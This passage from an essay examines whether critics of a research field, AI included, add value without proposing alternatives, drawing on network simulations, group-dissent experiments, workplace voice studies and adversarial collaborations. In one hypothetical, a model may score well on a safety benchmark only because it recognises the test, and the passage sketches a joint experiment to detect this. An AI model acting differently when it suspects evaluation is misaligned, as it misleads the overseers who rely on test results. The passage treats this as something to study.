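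The advantage of a ring was larger when each researcher ran fewer trials, because small samples mislead people more often. Sparse links therefore matter mainly when a group is small, has little data or is choosing between nearly equal options. When the options are nearly equal, the group also loses very little each time it uses the worse one. AI has many researchers, which suggests the effect should be weak. But only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so evidence about how a rival approach works at full scale may be as scarce as in a small group.

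Rosenstock and colleagues also doubt that less communication is a good remedy, because it would deprive researchers of each other's data exactly when data are hard to get. They would rather have some people keep exploring both options, or require more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. But they think the need for transient diversity is well supported, because it appears in all the models they discuss.

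### Agents who never change their minds

Zollman's stubborn researchers report their results honestly and eventually change their minds in response to the evidence. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added biased agents who only want to persuade the community of their own view. Wu and O'Connor cite this model as a warning that such agents may keep a group from ever agreeing. Rosenstock and colleagues note that well-connected groups do better against biased agents, presumably because honest results then reach more people. Advice drawn from one model can therefore be wrong in another.

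A company can mislead a field without corrupting anyone. In a later paper, Holman and Bruner pointed out that when scientists use different methods, a company can fund those whose methods tend to give the results it wants. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Bruner studied propagandists who pass on only the genuine findings that suit them. Suppose a new treatment works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. About 17% of honest studies with ten patients each will find that the new treatment worked in fewer than half the patients. With 100 patients per study, that happens less than 2% of the time. Someone who funds a hundred of the ten-patient studies can expect about seventeen honest but misleading results to publicise. A critic who runs many small tests of a chatbot and publishes only the failures can mislead people in the same way.

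Another method is to give scientists something else to study. Wu and O'Connor mention that tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, simulated both tactics by having industry steer researchers towards uninformative experiments and publish only those of its private results that were misleading. The simulated researchers also exchange arguments, and the model's assumptions are very optimistic, but Schöppl still found industry influence to be a plausible threat.

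In *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, Coates finds that suppressing suspicious results usually backfires. In his model, ten scientists choose between options that succeed 50% and 51% of the time. Some of them also review results for a journal, and they reject any result that contradicts the views of every reviewer. This typically makes the group less likely to agree on the better option, even if one scientist is deliberately producing biased evidence. But when the group does agree on the better option, it does so faster, and late in a debate suppression is just as reliable as openness. Coates suggests that this could partly justify hiding dissent once the evidence for a theory is strong and a decision is urgent. The South African Medical Journal gave a similar reason when it stopped publishing articles that denied that HIV causes AIDS.

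### Who pays for testing the unpopular option?

Even honest researchers have little reason to work on an option they think is worse. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes exploration as a kind of public good, because the explorer bears the loss and everyone else learns from the result. Suppose that a researcher loses 20 units of progress by trying an unpopular option, and that the result is worth 5 units to each of ten people, including the researcher. The group would gain 50 units from a loss of 20, but the explorer would get back only 5, so each of them would rather let somebody else do it.

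Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman modeled how this free-rider problem affects a community, using agents that usually choose the option with the best record but occasionally try the other. A ring does better than a complete network when the agents rarely explore, but the complete network does better when they explore often, because they can share all their data without abandoning either option. Rosenstock and colleagues found that these differences also fade once one option is clearly better. Kummerfeld and Zollman argue that scientists left to themselves will explore less than would be best for the group.

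One could read LeCun's challenge to Marcus as a complaint about free riding. Someone who tells others to work on an unpopular approach, but doesn't work on it, is asking them to risk their own careers. This objection is fair against an engineer who could do the work, but weaker against a philosopher who could not, or a critic who is asking a funder to pay for it.

Wu and O'Connor think funders are best placed to solve this problem. An ideal community would put most of its effort into the most promising option and a little into the others. Nobody can assign topics to academics, but funders can set aside some money for less promising work. Wu and O'Connor suggest long grants for laboratories that could not easily switch back to a neglected topic, and compensation for scientists who take on risky projects. Where experts disagree about which projects are promising, funders could hold a lottery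 that gives the preferred ones better odds. Funders in the same field could also coordinate so that they don't all back the same approach.

Ethics sets a limit in medicine, because doctors should not give patients a treatment they believe is worse. If experts really disagree, a funder can pay each of them to test the treatment they prefer. A practical limit matters more for AI, because businesses fund 72% of US research and development and carry out 75% of it, and they may not want what public funders want.

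Wu and O'Connor also assess other ways to keep a community testing several options, including some that nobody would choose deliberately. In one of Wu's models, a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group. The dominant group therefore has less data and spends longer on poor options. The marginalised group learns from everyone's results and reaches the truth more often. In another model, companies read published research but keep their own results private, and gain the same advantage over academics. This second model seems relevant to AI companies that use public research and publish little.

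| Way of keeping several options under test | Wu and O'Connor's assessment |
|---|---|
| Funders support some unpopular work | Promising, especially when getting the right answer matters more than speed |
| Companies have to share their research | Promising, but needs a delay or patents so that companies still do the research |
| More demographic diversity, and more attention to researchers whom colleagues ignore | Promising, and right for other reasons |
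| Scientists communicate less | Usually harmful, though useful for short periods of independent checking |
| Scientists are stubborn or favour evidence for their own views | May help in small amounts, but risky to encourage |
| A dominant group ignores a marginalised one | Unjust, and the dominant group learns less |

Their example of useful isolation is the Event Horizon Telescope, for which four teams separately made images of a black hole before comparing them. The teams were all studying the same object, so they were keeping their methods separate rather than developing rival theories.

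### Changing your mind and changing your work

In most bandit models, researchers share results but not opinions, and always test whatever they believe is best. *The Mix Matters*, a 2025 paper by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, separates what scientists believe from what they work on. In its simulations, everyone sees all the data and then learns what the others believe. Steadfast agents ignore these opinions, while conciliatory agents average them or, in another version, keep their own estimate but become less confident in it. Every member of a group follows the same rule, so the simulations don't show how a few steadfast dissenters affect a conciliatory majority.

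When agents always tested the option they thought best, steadfast groups did much better than conciliatory ones. Conciliatory agents average their opinions, so they end up with the same belief and test the same option, and an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better one. But when agents had a 0.5% chance in each round of testing the other option, the two kinds of group did equally well. Under a third rule, agents stayed with their current option until the other had looked better for a set number of rounds. With a wait of ten rounds, steadfast groups still had an advantage. With a wait of fifty rounds and ten members, steadfast groups succeeded 95.7% of the time and conciliatory groups 93.1%.

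A scientist can admit that the majority may well be right and still usefully work on the minority view. *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) suggests that standing firm is more appropriate when more evidence is on the way. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover should both become less confident, but research teams with different explanations of a rare disease may do better to pursue their own ideas until someone can settle the question.

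These results mostly favour critics who build rival systems. LeCun's company resembles an agent who keeps testing an unpopular option, and its results will be informative whether or not he is right. A critic who only holds an unpopular opinion produces no results. In the conciliatory groups, whose members average their beliefs, a minority opinion shifts the average a little and disappears within one round. The benefits Zollman found come from agents testing different options, and researchers in a field could disagree a great deal while all testing the same one.

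### What a critic can add without testing the rival

Small changes to the models give critics a larger role. Suppose Zollman's four medical researchers are joined by a critic who treats no patients but shows that a flaw in C's experiment made its result worthless. Everyone discards that result, and D's probability that the new treatment is better rises from 0.46 to 0.56. D goes back to using it, and the group has another chance to discover that it is better. This undercutting objection has the same effect as D never hearing about C's result, but it doesn't keep good data from anyone. An expert on stains could have done the same for ulcer research in 1954.

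However, the critic has to be right about the flaw. If the new treatment starts out equally likely to be better or worse, then after two bad results in a row it is worse 69% of the time. A critic who always found an excuse to dismiss one of those results would usually keep D on an inferior treatment.

Testers can help by examining the dominant approach. Suppose researchers expect it to succeed 55% of the time and a rival 52%. If a tester shows that the true figure for the dominant approach is 50%, researchers who choose the approach that looks best will switch to the rival and start learning about it. Coates counts such a result as dissent, along with good results for the rival, so his warning about suppression applies to testers too. The 1978 reports that ulcers came back after acid treatment were evidence of this kind.

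But suppose researchers expect the dominant approach to succeed 50% of the time and its rival 48%, while the true rates are 50% and 60%. Even careful tests of the dominant approach will only confirm the 50% estimate, so nobody will switch. Coates notes that a community can have accurate beliefs about the worse option and still never discover that the other is better. Testing the dominant approach corrects overconfidence in it, but if a field is too pessimistic about a rival, someone has to try the rival or find a mistake in the evidence against it.

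A critic may also know something that others don't. Zollman uses a model called an information cascade to explain how groups can ignore such knowledge. People take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag, then announcing whether they think it contains more red or more blue. Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth then draws two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so their marbles and the fourth person's add up to either three of each colour or four reds and two blues. Red is therefore the sensible guess. The third person would have said red whatever they drew, and so will everyone after the fourth. The whole group can end up wrong even if their combined marbles would have given the right answer.

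If the fourth person reported the two blue marbles instead of a best guess, everyone later in the line would have better information. A critic who builds nothing can help in the same way by reporting what they have seen, because this doesn't involve proposing an alternative that someone would need to develop. It doesn't help if the critic has no evidence of their own. Someone who repeats a popular criticism of AI is like the people at the end of the line, and readers should not count them as an independent witness.

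Bandit models also start with a fixed list of options, so they cannot represent a critic whose objection makes someone think of a new approach, as Kuhn thought a sense of crisis could. Wu and O'Connor raise a related problem. A drug may be worse than its competitor but become extremely useful in combination with another therapy that nobody has tried yet. A community that drops the drug as soon as the evidence favours its competitor will miss this, so it may need to explore much longer than the simple models imply.

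### Simulations in which agents attack theories

AnneMarie Borg, Daniel Frey, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer come closest to testing criticism itself, with a model in which agents exchange arguments. Justin and colleagues, who include Šešelja and Straßer, describe how it works. Each theory is a set of arguments that don't conflict with each other but can attack arguments from other theories. As the agents explore the theories, they discover more arguments and attacks, and gradually learn which theory is easiest to defend. They also decide when to leave one theory and explore another, so the theory they accept can differ from the one they work on.

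The idea of an attack goes back to Phan Minh Dung's 1995 model of argumentation. That model can represent the objection to safety benchmarks, in which a tester attacks the inference from a high refusal rate to safety. If the AI system refuses just as often on a test it could not recognise, the developer has defeated the attack and can use the original argument again. In a bandit model, the tester and the developer could only report how often each option succeeded.

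According to Zollman's review, Borg and colleagues found that the effect of communication on such a community depends on how agents share information and whether they are willing to share arguments against the theory they are currently working on. This gives criticism a role that it doesn't have in the bandit models. It also suggests that independent critics can be useful, because a developer may be reluctant to publicise objections to its own method.

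The support for critics who don't build is still indirect. In this model, attacks come from the arguments of rival theories, and every agent is exploring a theory, so none looks only for weaknesses. The result supports openness about objections, including among people who build, but it doesn't show how many members of a field could stop building and only object.

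## Experiments on dissent in groups

Experiments with people are closer than the simulations to the case of a critic who doesn't build alternatives, because researchers can choose who disagrees and observe the effect on the group.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published experiments that compared people who really disagree with a group and people who disagree because someone asked them to. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case, and read arguments that the researchers had prepared but that seemed to come from three other people. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others also favoured a low award. The third, person B, either agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued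 for one because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments for the high award were the same in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them, separating people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read. The devil's advocate mainly led people to find support for the view they already held rather than consider other possibilities.

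In another experiment, Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one who believed the assigned position and one who believed the opposite. They measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter was better at stimulating solutions than all three, including the devil's advocate who believed the assigned position.

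In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't argue properly with someone who is pretending, and that a lone challenger frees others to think even if the challenger is wrong. This complicates Davis's point that an objection is equally useful whoever wrote it. Davis was talking about whether the objection is correct, which doesn't depend on sincerity, but sincerity did change how Nemeth's participants thought about the same words. A language model told to find fault with a plan is also playing a role, so it may have the same weakness.

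These experiments don't isolate criticism that comes without an alternative, because in a dispute over a sum of money, rejecting the low figure is almost the same as proposing a higher one. Having more varied thoughts also isn't the same as reaching a better decision.

### Does a critic need a counter-plan?

Management researchers have studied two ways of building criticism into a decision. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, as a Macmillan textbook defines it, the critics also propose their own solution. Comparing the two in the laboratory directly addresses whether critics should have to offer an alternative.

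Both methods seem to be better than no criticism. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups using either method performed better than groups that only received advice from experts. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. So an objection can improve a decision even when the objector has no alternative plan.

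Whether the counter-plan adds anything is less clear. Researchers in strategic management disagreed about this, and Schwenk (1989) pooled their studies in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* to try to resolve the dispute. The answer may depend on what one measures. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task with no clear structure. The groups that used devil's advocacy based their plans on better assumptions, but took longer to produce them than the groups that used dialectical inquiry. This may be because attacking a plan exposes its weak points, while a rival plan gives people something to adopt, but 25 groups are too few to settle the question.

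Both methods also impose a structure on the discussion, which may account for some of the benefit. Nemeth's results suggest that sincere critics may achieve more than the critics in these studies, who were playing a part.

### A hiring decision in which nobody has the whole file

Dissent may also help a group use what its members already know. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 447 students, who worked in groups of three to choose a pilot for an airline. Of the four candidates, C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad.

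Each member saw only part of this information. Everyone learned all four strengths of A, B and D, but each person learned only two of the six faults of each. For C, everyone learned all three faults, but each person learned only three of the seven strengths. C therefore looked worse to each member than the other candidates did. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can see which option is best only by combining what they know.

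The students studied their information, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed everything back. The researchers then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed about the candidates. They told each group that one candidate was clearly the best and that the members held different information. After excluding 14 groups because of problems with the videotapes, they had results for 135.

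| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members had the complete information | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. They also spent a little less of their discussion on facts that everybody knew and on facts that supported what the speaker already thought. In one of the groups that agreed, the members mentioned no information and just told each other whom they preferred, then chose that candidate. Statistically, the extra discussion of candidate C accounted for the better decisions of the groups that disagreed. It made little difference whether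 one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

The improvement from 7% to 26% matters most for critics, because nobody in those groups started with the right answer. It is also the shakier result, because it depends on very few groups. Two of the 28 groups that agreed chose correctly. If one more had, the p-value from the same test would have risen from 0.044 to about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

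Earlier experiments were less encouraging. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced hidden profiles in 1985, groups designed to disagree found the best option 12% of the time and groups designed to agree 24%. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members different information, and that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of opinions. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with a lone dissenter talked longer but found the best option only 5% of the time, compared with 0% for unanimous groups. Groups in which everyone disagreed found it 50% of the time, but with only three options, one member always favoured the right one.

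The increase from 26% to 62% is firmer, and it supports the view that critics should bring an alternative. One person who favoured the best candidate, C, usually persuaded the group, despite having two colleagues against them and no way to prove the point alone. But these preferences were not randomly assigned. Only about one student in nine preferred C in a pilot test, and those who did may have been better judges in general.

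### What faults alone could have achieved

Every dissenter in the pilot experiment supported another candidate. The experiment therefore shows that a dissenter's alternative can be useful without being good, but it doesn't show that dissent is useful without an alternative. This counts against requiring critics to propose something better, but not against asking them to propose some alternative.

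The candidates' files show that criticism alone could have been enough to identify the best candidate. Suppose the three members had reported only the faults they knew about and had recommended nobody. Each member would then have known of six faults and four strengths for each of A, B and D. C would still have appeared to have three of each, because everyone already knew C's faults. If every attribute counts equally, C would have become the best choice without anyone speaking in C's favour. Reporting only strengths would have worked too, since C would then have had seven strengths and three faults, compared with four and two for the others. These results are calculated from the files and were not observed in the experiment, because no group followed either rule.

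### Concerns and suggestions at work

The most direct evidence comes from workplaces. Organisational psychologists use "voice" to mean speaking up at work to improve things, and they distinguish two forms. Promotive voice means suggesting new ideas, while prohibitive voice means expressing concern about something harmful. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) describes a standard questionnaire for measuring both. One item for promotive voice is about raising suggestions to improve the unit's working procedure, and one for prohibitive voice is about daring to point out problems even if this would damage relationships with colleagues.

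Li, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *The Content of the Message Matters*, collected data from 88 production teams. The workers were at a large chemical firm in China, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Breaking Down the Effects of Speaking Up* (2018). Teams whose members made more suggestions had larger gains in productivity, and innovation explained the link. Teams whose members raised more concerns had larger gains in safety, because they monitored their work more closely. The safety effect was stronger in teams with a poor safety record.

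If AI research resembles this, a critic's value depends on what one measures. A funder who counts new methods may conclude that critics who warn of danger contribute nothing, just as a chemical plant manager who looked only at output would. The comparison also suggests that plenty of criticism does not make up for a shortage of proposals, or the reverse.

Li and colleagues' evidence is correlational, so perhaps workers speak more freely once their plant is becoming safer. Li and Tangirala (2022), in *How Employees' Voice Helps Teams Remain Resilient*, partly addressed this problem. They followed 172 production teams through changes that disrupted their routines, then ran a field experiment with 88 teams elsewhere, in which team members received training, incentives and opportunities to speak up. The results generally supported their theory that voicing concerns limits losses just after a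 disruption, by helping teams manage errors, and that making suggestions then speeds up recovery.

Research teams may need members to raise concerns for other reasons. In *Differential implications of team member promotive and prohibitive voice on innovation performance*, Liang, Shu and Farh (2019) surveyed 78 research and development teams. Teams whose members raised more concerns were more innovative, because the concerns led them to reflect on how they were working. This held both while teams were generating ideas and while they were carrying them out, although Liang and colleagues had expected the stage to matter. The benefit levelled off when concerns were very frequent, which fits the share version of the alternative requirement, in which a field can use only so many critics. But that is a much milder problem than the one Sabien describes, where critics drive out the people who build.

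Researchers would count a report of a danger as prohibitive even if it suggested a way to remove the danger, so a concern is not quite the same as criticism without an alternative. Nieberle and Fladerer cite a 2024 paper by Krefft and colleagues that objects to the two categories for a similar reason. The paper proposes recording separately whether a message aims at innovation or at preventing harm, whether it describes a situation or suggests an improvement, and whether the issue is present or future. Studies that did so could compare concerns with and without a remedy.

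### Why useful critics may get poor ratings

Studies of individual workers seem to contradict the studies of teams. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) found that people who make more suggestions tend to perform better in their jobs, while those who raise more concerns tend to perform worse.

Both findings could be true. A worker who keeps reporting hazards may prevent accidents while falling behind on other tasks or annoying the person who evaluates them. Or people who do their jobs badly may complain more. A correlation between raising concerns and performance can't distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence that raising concerns is useless.

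There is more direct evidence that listeners prefer critics who offer solutions. In three laboratory studies, Whiting and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of message, source, and context*, varied whether an employee who spoke up recommended a solution. Nieberle and Fladerer report in their review of 163 articles that people liked employees more when they recommended a solution, and thought them more helpful and constructive. Other studies in the review found that managers are more likely to back a suggestion than a concern, and that colleagues see people who make suggestions, but not people who raise concerns, as more ethical.

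This explains why the weight version of the alternative requirement is so common, but doesn't justify it. Whiting and colleagues measured what people thought of the speaker, and a team could prefer colleagues who offer solutions and still be safer with some who only report problems. Still, a critic who brings a proposal will probably find it easier to get a hearing from an AI company.

Adding a proposal to a criticism doesn't always help. Burris and colleagues found in 2022 that managers respond less favourably to messages that mix concerns and suggestions than to messages that contain only one or the other, because mixed messages take more effort to understand. Most experiments on how managers react to being challenged use mixed messages. In a typical experiment, a manager announces a plan, and an employee criticises it and proposes another. If the manager feels threatened, nobody can tell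 whether the criticism or the rival plan was responsible.

The expectation that critics offer alternatives has influenced what researchers study. A widely cited 1998 definition of voice, or speaking up, is challenge meant "to improve rather than merely criticize". Most later studies measured suggestions, including many whose theories were about speaking up in general, so researchers know much less about raising concerns.

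### When disagreement harms a team

On average, teams that argue more about their work don't perform better, which suggests that dissent doesn't improve decisions everywhere. De Dreu and Weingart pooled 25 samples in 2003 and found a correlation of −0.23 between disagreement about the task and team performance. A larger analysis in 2012 put it close to zero. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, later pooled 268 samples on several kinds of conflict and estimated the correlation for task disagreement at −0.09.

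This effect is small, since a correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The correlation also varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.48 and 0.30, so in many settings teams that disagree more do better.

How personal the disagreement becomes seems to matter a lot. Personal friction correlated at −0.28 with performance, and conflict over status at −0.38. Disagreement about the task was more harmful in samples where it went together with personal friction. Baker (2018) argues that concerns are more likely than suggestions to cause such friction. This is the best support in the research on groups for Habryka's and Sabien's worries about hostile critics and competition for status, but it supports asking critics for courtesy more than asking for alternatives.

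Most of these studies measured conflict by asking team members about it, and failing teams have more to argue about. The negative correlation between conflict and performance was stronger when members also rated their own team's performance, and when researchers measured both at the same time, which suggests that some of the correlation comes from how the studies measured it. Reported conflict also differs from the dissent that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues created. Their groups began with different opinions and had to reach a unanimous decision in one sitting, while a team that reports a lot of conflict may never settle its disagreements.

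Who speaks up in a team may matter as much as how often people do. *The negative consequences of team voice* (2025) examines how the amount of speaking up in a team interacts with its distribution among members, and advises managers to look for people who are competent and have made valuable contributions before. That is a reason to consider a critic's record, though it need not include building anything.

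### Partly isolated teams

Experiments have also tested whether groups benefit from sharing less, as they sometimes do in Zollman's simulations. In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups invent things in a computer game. In some groups everyone could learn from everyone else, while other groups of the same size were only partly connected. Members of fully connected groups copied whoever was most successful and soon had similar solutions. The partly connected groups kept more varied solutions and used them to develop complex ones that the fully connected groups never reached.

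Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had found the opposite in 2012. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem. Groups did better when their networks spread information quickly, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a problem that was supposed to favour slower networks.

The results may have differed because players in Derex and Boyd's game could combine different inventions into something better, which made variety valuable, while Mason and Watts's players were looking for a good solution that others could copy, so hearing about one quickly helped. A rival approach to AI is more like an invention in Derex and Boyd's game if its ideas can later improve the dominant approach. However, everyone in both experiments was searching for solutions, so neither included a critic who only pointed out problems with other people's.

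### From a hiring task to a research field

The students choosing a pilot knew that there was a right answer and that their group had the information to find it. Researchers can't be sure of either. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, which found that groups perform better on problems with a correct answer than when they are seeking a consensus of opinion or judgment. More open discussion would not have helped ulcer researchers much in 1954 if they were all relying on the same misleading stain.

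The airline also had to hire one of four people, so faults in three of them counted in favour of the fourth. AI researchers have no complete list of possible approaches. A critic who finds serious faults in language models makes world models look better, but may also raise the probability that the right approach is one nobody has thought of.

Each student also had facts that the others lacked. Testers often do too, because they have results that nobody else has seen, as do employees who report hazards in their own plant. A commentator who has read the same papers as everyone else is less likely to. An experiment in which the dissenter knows something new is therefore weak evidence about critics who repeat a familiar objection, even if they sincerely believe it.

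The students lost about ten minutes by disagreeing, while a research group can lose several years by following a mistaken critic. A single laboratory session is also too short for authors to tire of criticism and leave, or for newcomers to notice that critics gain status with less work. The workplace studies cover longer periods, but they look at people who speak up inside their own organisations, where colleagues know them and can often see whether a reported hazard is real.

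A variation on the pilot experiment would more directly test the requirement to offer an alternative. Researchers could give one member of each group a list of the wrong candidates' faults and randomly decide whether that person may recommend someone or only object. If the groups chose equally well in both cases, the recommendation would have added nothing to the objections. The researchers could then repeat the experiment without telling the groups that a best candidate exists, which would make the groups' situation a little more like that of a field that doesn't know whether any of its current approaches will work.

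## Adversarial collaboration between critics and builders

The students in the pilot experiment had to agree on a candidate after arguing for less than half an hour, but scientists can argue for decades, with each side running experiments that suit its own view. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together, fix each side's predictions beforehand, and publish the result jointly. A critic who builds nothing can take part, because the study requires the critic's predictions but not a rival system.

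### From a complaint to a joint paper

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published an eight-point protocol for adversarial collaboration. It starts with the advice that anyone tempted to write a critique of a recent paper should consider proposing joint research instead. The three believed the method was new, but an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later acknowledged an earlier collaboration between Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, with Edwin Locke.

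Suppose a developer says that its model refuses 95% of harmful requests on a safety benchmark because it is generally reluctant to do harm. A critic suspects that the model refuses partly because it recognises the test. The two begin by describing each other's views until each accepts the other's description. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) mentions this step as common in such protocols. At this stage, the critic supplies an objection clear enough for the developer to repeat. Some disputes may end here, because scholars sometimes seem to disagree only because they use the same word for different things, as *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) points out.

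Next they look for a claim on which they differ. Both accept the 95%, but they make different predictions about what happens when a harmful request doesn't look like a test. The critic contributes this rival hypothesis. They then agree on a test, such as 500 harmful requests hidden in ordinary office work. They also agree on an arbiter, a colleague they both trust, to settle arguments over the design and control the data. The critic can point out features the developer may have overlooked that might reveal that it is a test.

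Before anyone runs the test, both sides record their predictions with the arbiter. The developer predicts that the model will refuse at least 90% of the requests, and the critic predicts less than 70%. Each also says which results would change their mind, even slightly, and how they would interpret a result they don't expect. Because the predictions are on record, neither side can claim afterward to have predicted a refusal rate of 80%.

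Mellers and colleagues advise both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment, and everyone works to deadlines because delays cause conflict. Finally, they publish a joint paper with agreed conclusions and separate comments, whose length the arbiter limits. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other. In these stages, the critic contributes a follow-up experiment and an interpretation, and co-authors a paper that may prove the critic wrong.

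A critic can take part in an adversarial collaboration without building a better benchmark or a safer model. But they must say what they expect to see, because the arbiter can't record a prediction from someone who says only that "something else" is going on.

### Bank tellers and feminists

Mellers and colleagues used adversarial collaboration to study a famous puzzle. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance to a stereotype.

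In 1996 they found the effect again when they asked different groups of students how many women like Linda fitted each description. Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" is ambiguous. "We invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are either friends or colleagues, and students who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way should give a higher number. This was an undercutting objection because, if Hertwig was right, the high estimates were not evidence of a mistake, whatever the truth about stereotypes.

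Hertwig proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that it would eliminate the effect. Kahneman predicted that the effect would remain. Both expected the effect to disappear with "bank tellers who are feminists". Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each student considered just one of the descriptions and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it.

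| Description | Experiment 1: one extra category | Experiment 2: no extra category | Experiment 3: five extra categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In Experiment 1, all three combined descriptions produced the effect, so Kahneman was right about "and are", and both men were wrong about "who are". The students had also estimated the number of high school teachers, and Hertwig asked for an experiment without that extra category. In that experiment, the effect disappeared with both of the clearer phrases, which Kahneman called a complete surprise. Kahneman then ran a follow-up in which the students ranked several categories before estimating, and the effect returned for "and are".

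Neither man gave up his theory. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that the experiments had found conditions in which people don't rely on the stereotype. They also agreed that people are more likely to make the mistake when they compare categories, which neither had set out to test.

Later researchers had a clear experiment to repeat. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated it with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They again found the conjunction effect with Linda, and found no support for ambiguity as its cause. FORRT's catalogue of replications still classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, because a second story, about a man called James, produced no effect.

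### A test that embarrassed two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly towards the back of the brain.

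*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of this group, the Cogitate Consortium. Supporters of both theories helped design the study and agreed beforehand which results would count as a failure, but they took no part in collecting or analysing the data. Neutral researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients.

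Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The prefrontal cortex carried information about whether a picture showed a face or an object, but little or none about which way a face was turned, although participants could clearly see this.

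Integrated information theory passed the test of duration, because some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. It failed on another central prediction, that regions at the back would stay synchronised for that whole time, because the researchers found only brief synchrony. This failure is less certain than the absence of the second burst, because they had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, whereas the same methods could detect such bursts elsewhere in the brain.

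The consortium refused to name a winner. It followed Lakatos in treating failed predictions as more informative than successful ones, and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Each side wrote its own comment. Supporters of integrated information theory concluded that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness, but accepted that the synchrony prediction had failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that workspace supporters have also published their own interpretation, and argues that the study revealed more about the limits of brain measurements than about either theory.

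Debate in the wider field was less polite. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a low point in 2023, the year the consortium announced its first results and more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. A joint study binds only its participants, and Ferrante and colleagues concede that even those theorists could change their claims about brain regions and keep the mathematical core.

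Both sides in this study were rival builders because each had a theory to defend. The neutral researchers acted as testers, and their results counted against both theories without supporting a third. Readers therefore had a reason to shift some probability from the two theories to an unspecified alternative.

### Eight weeks on whether AI will destroy humanity

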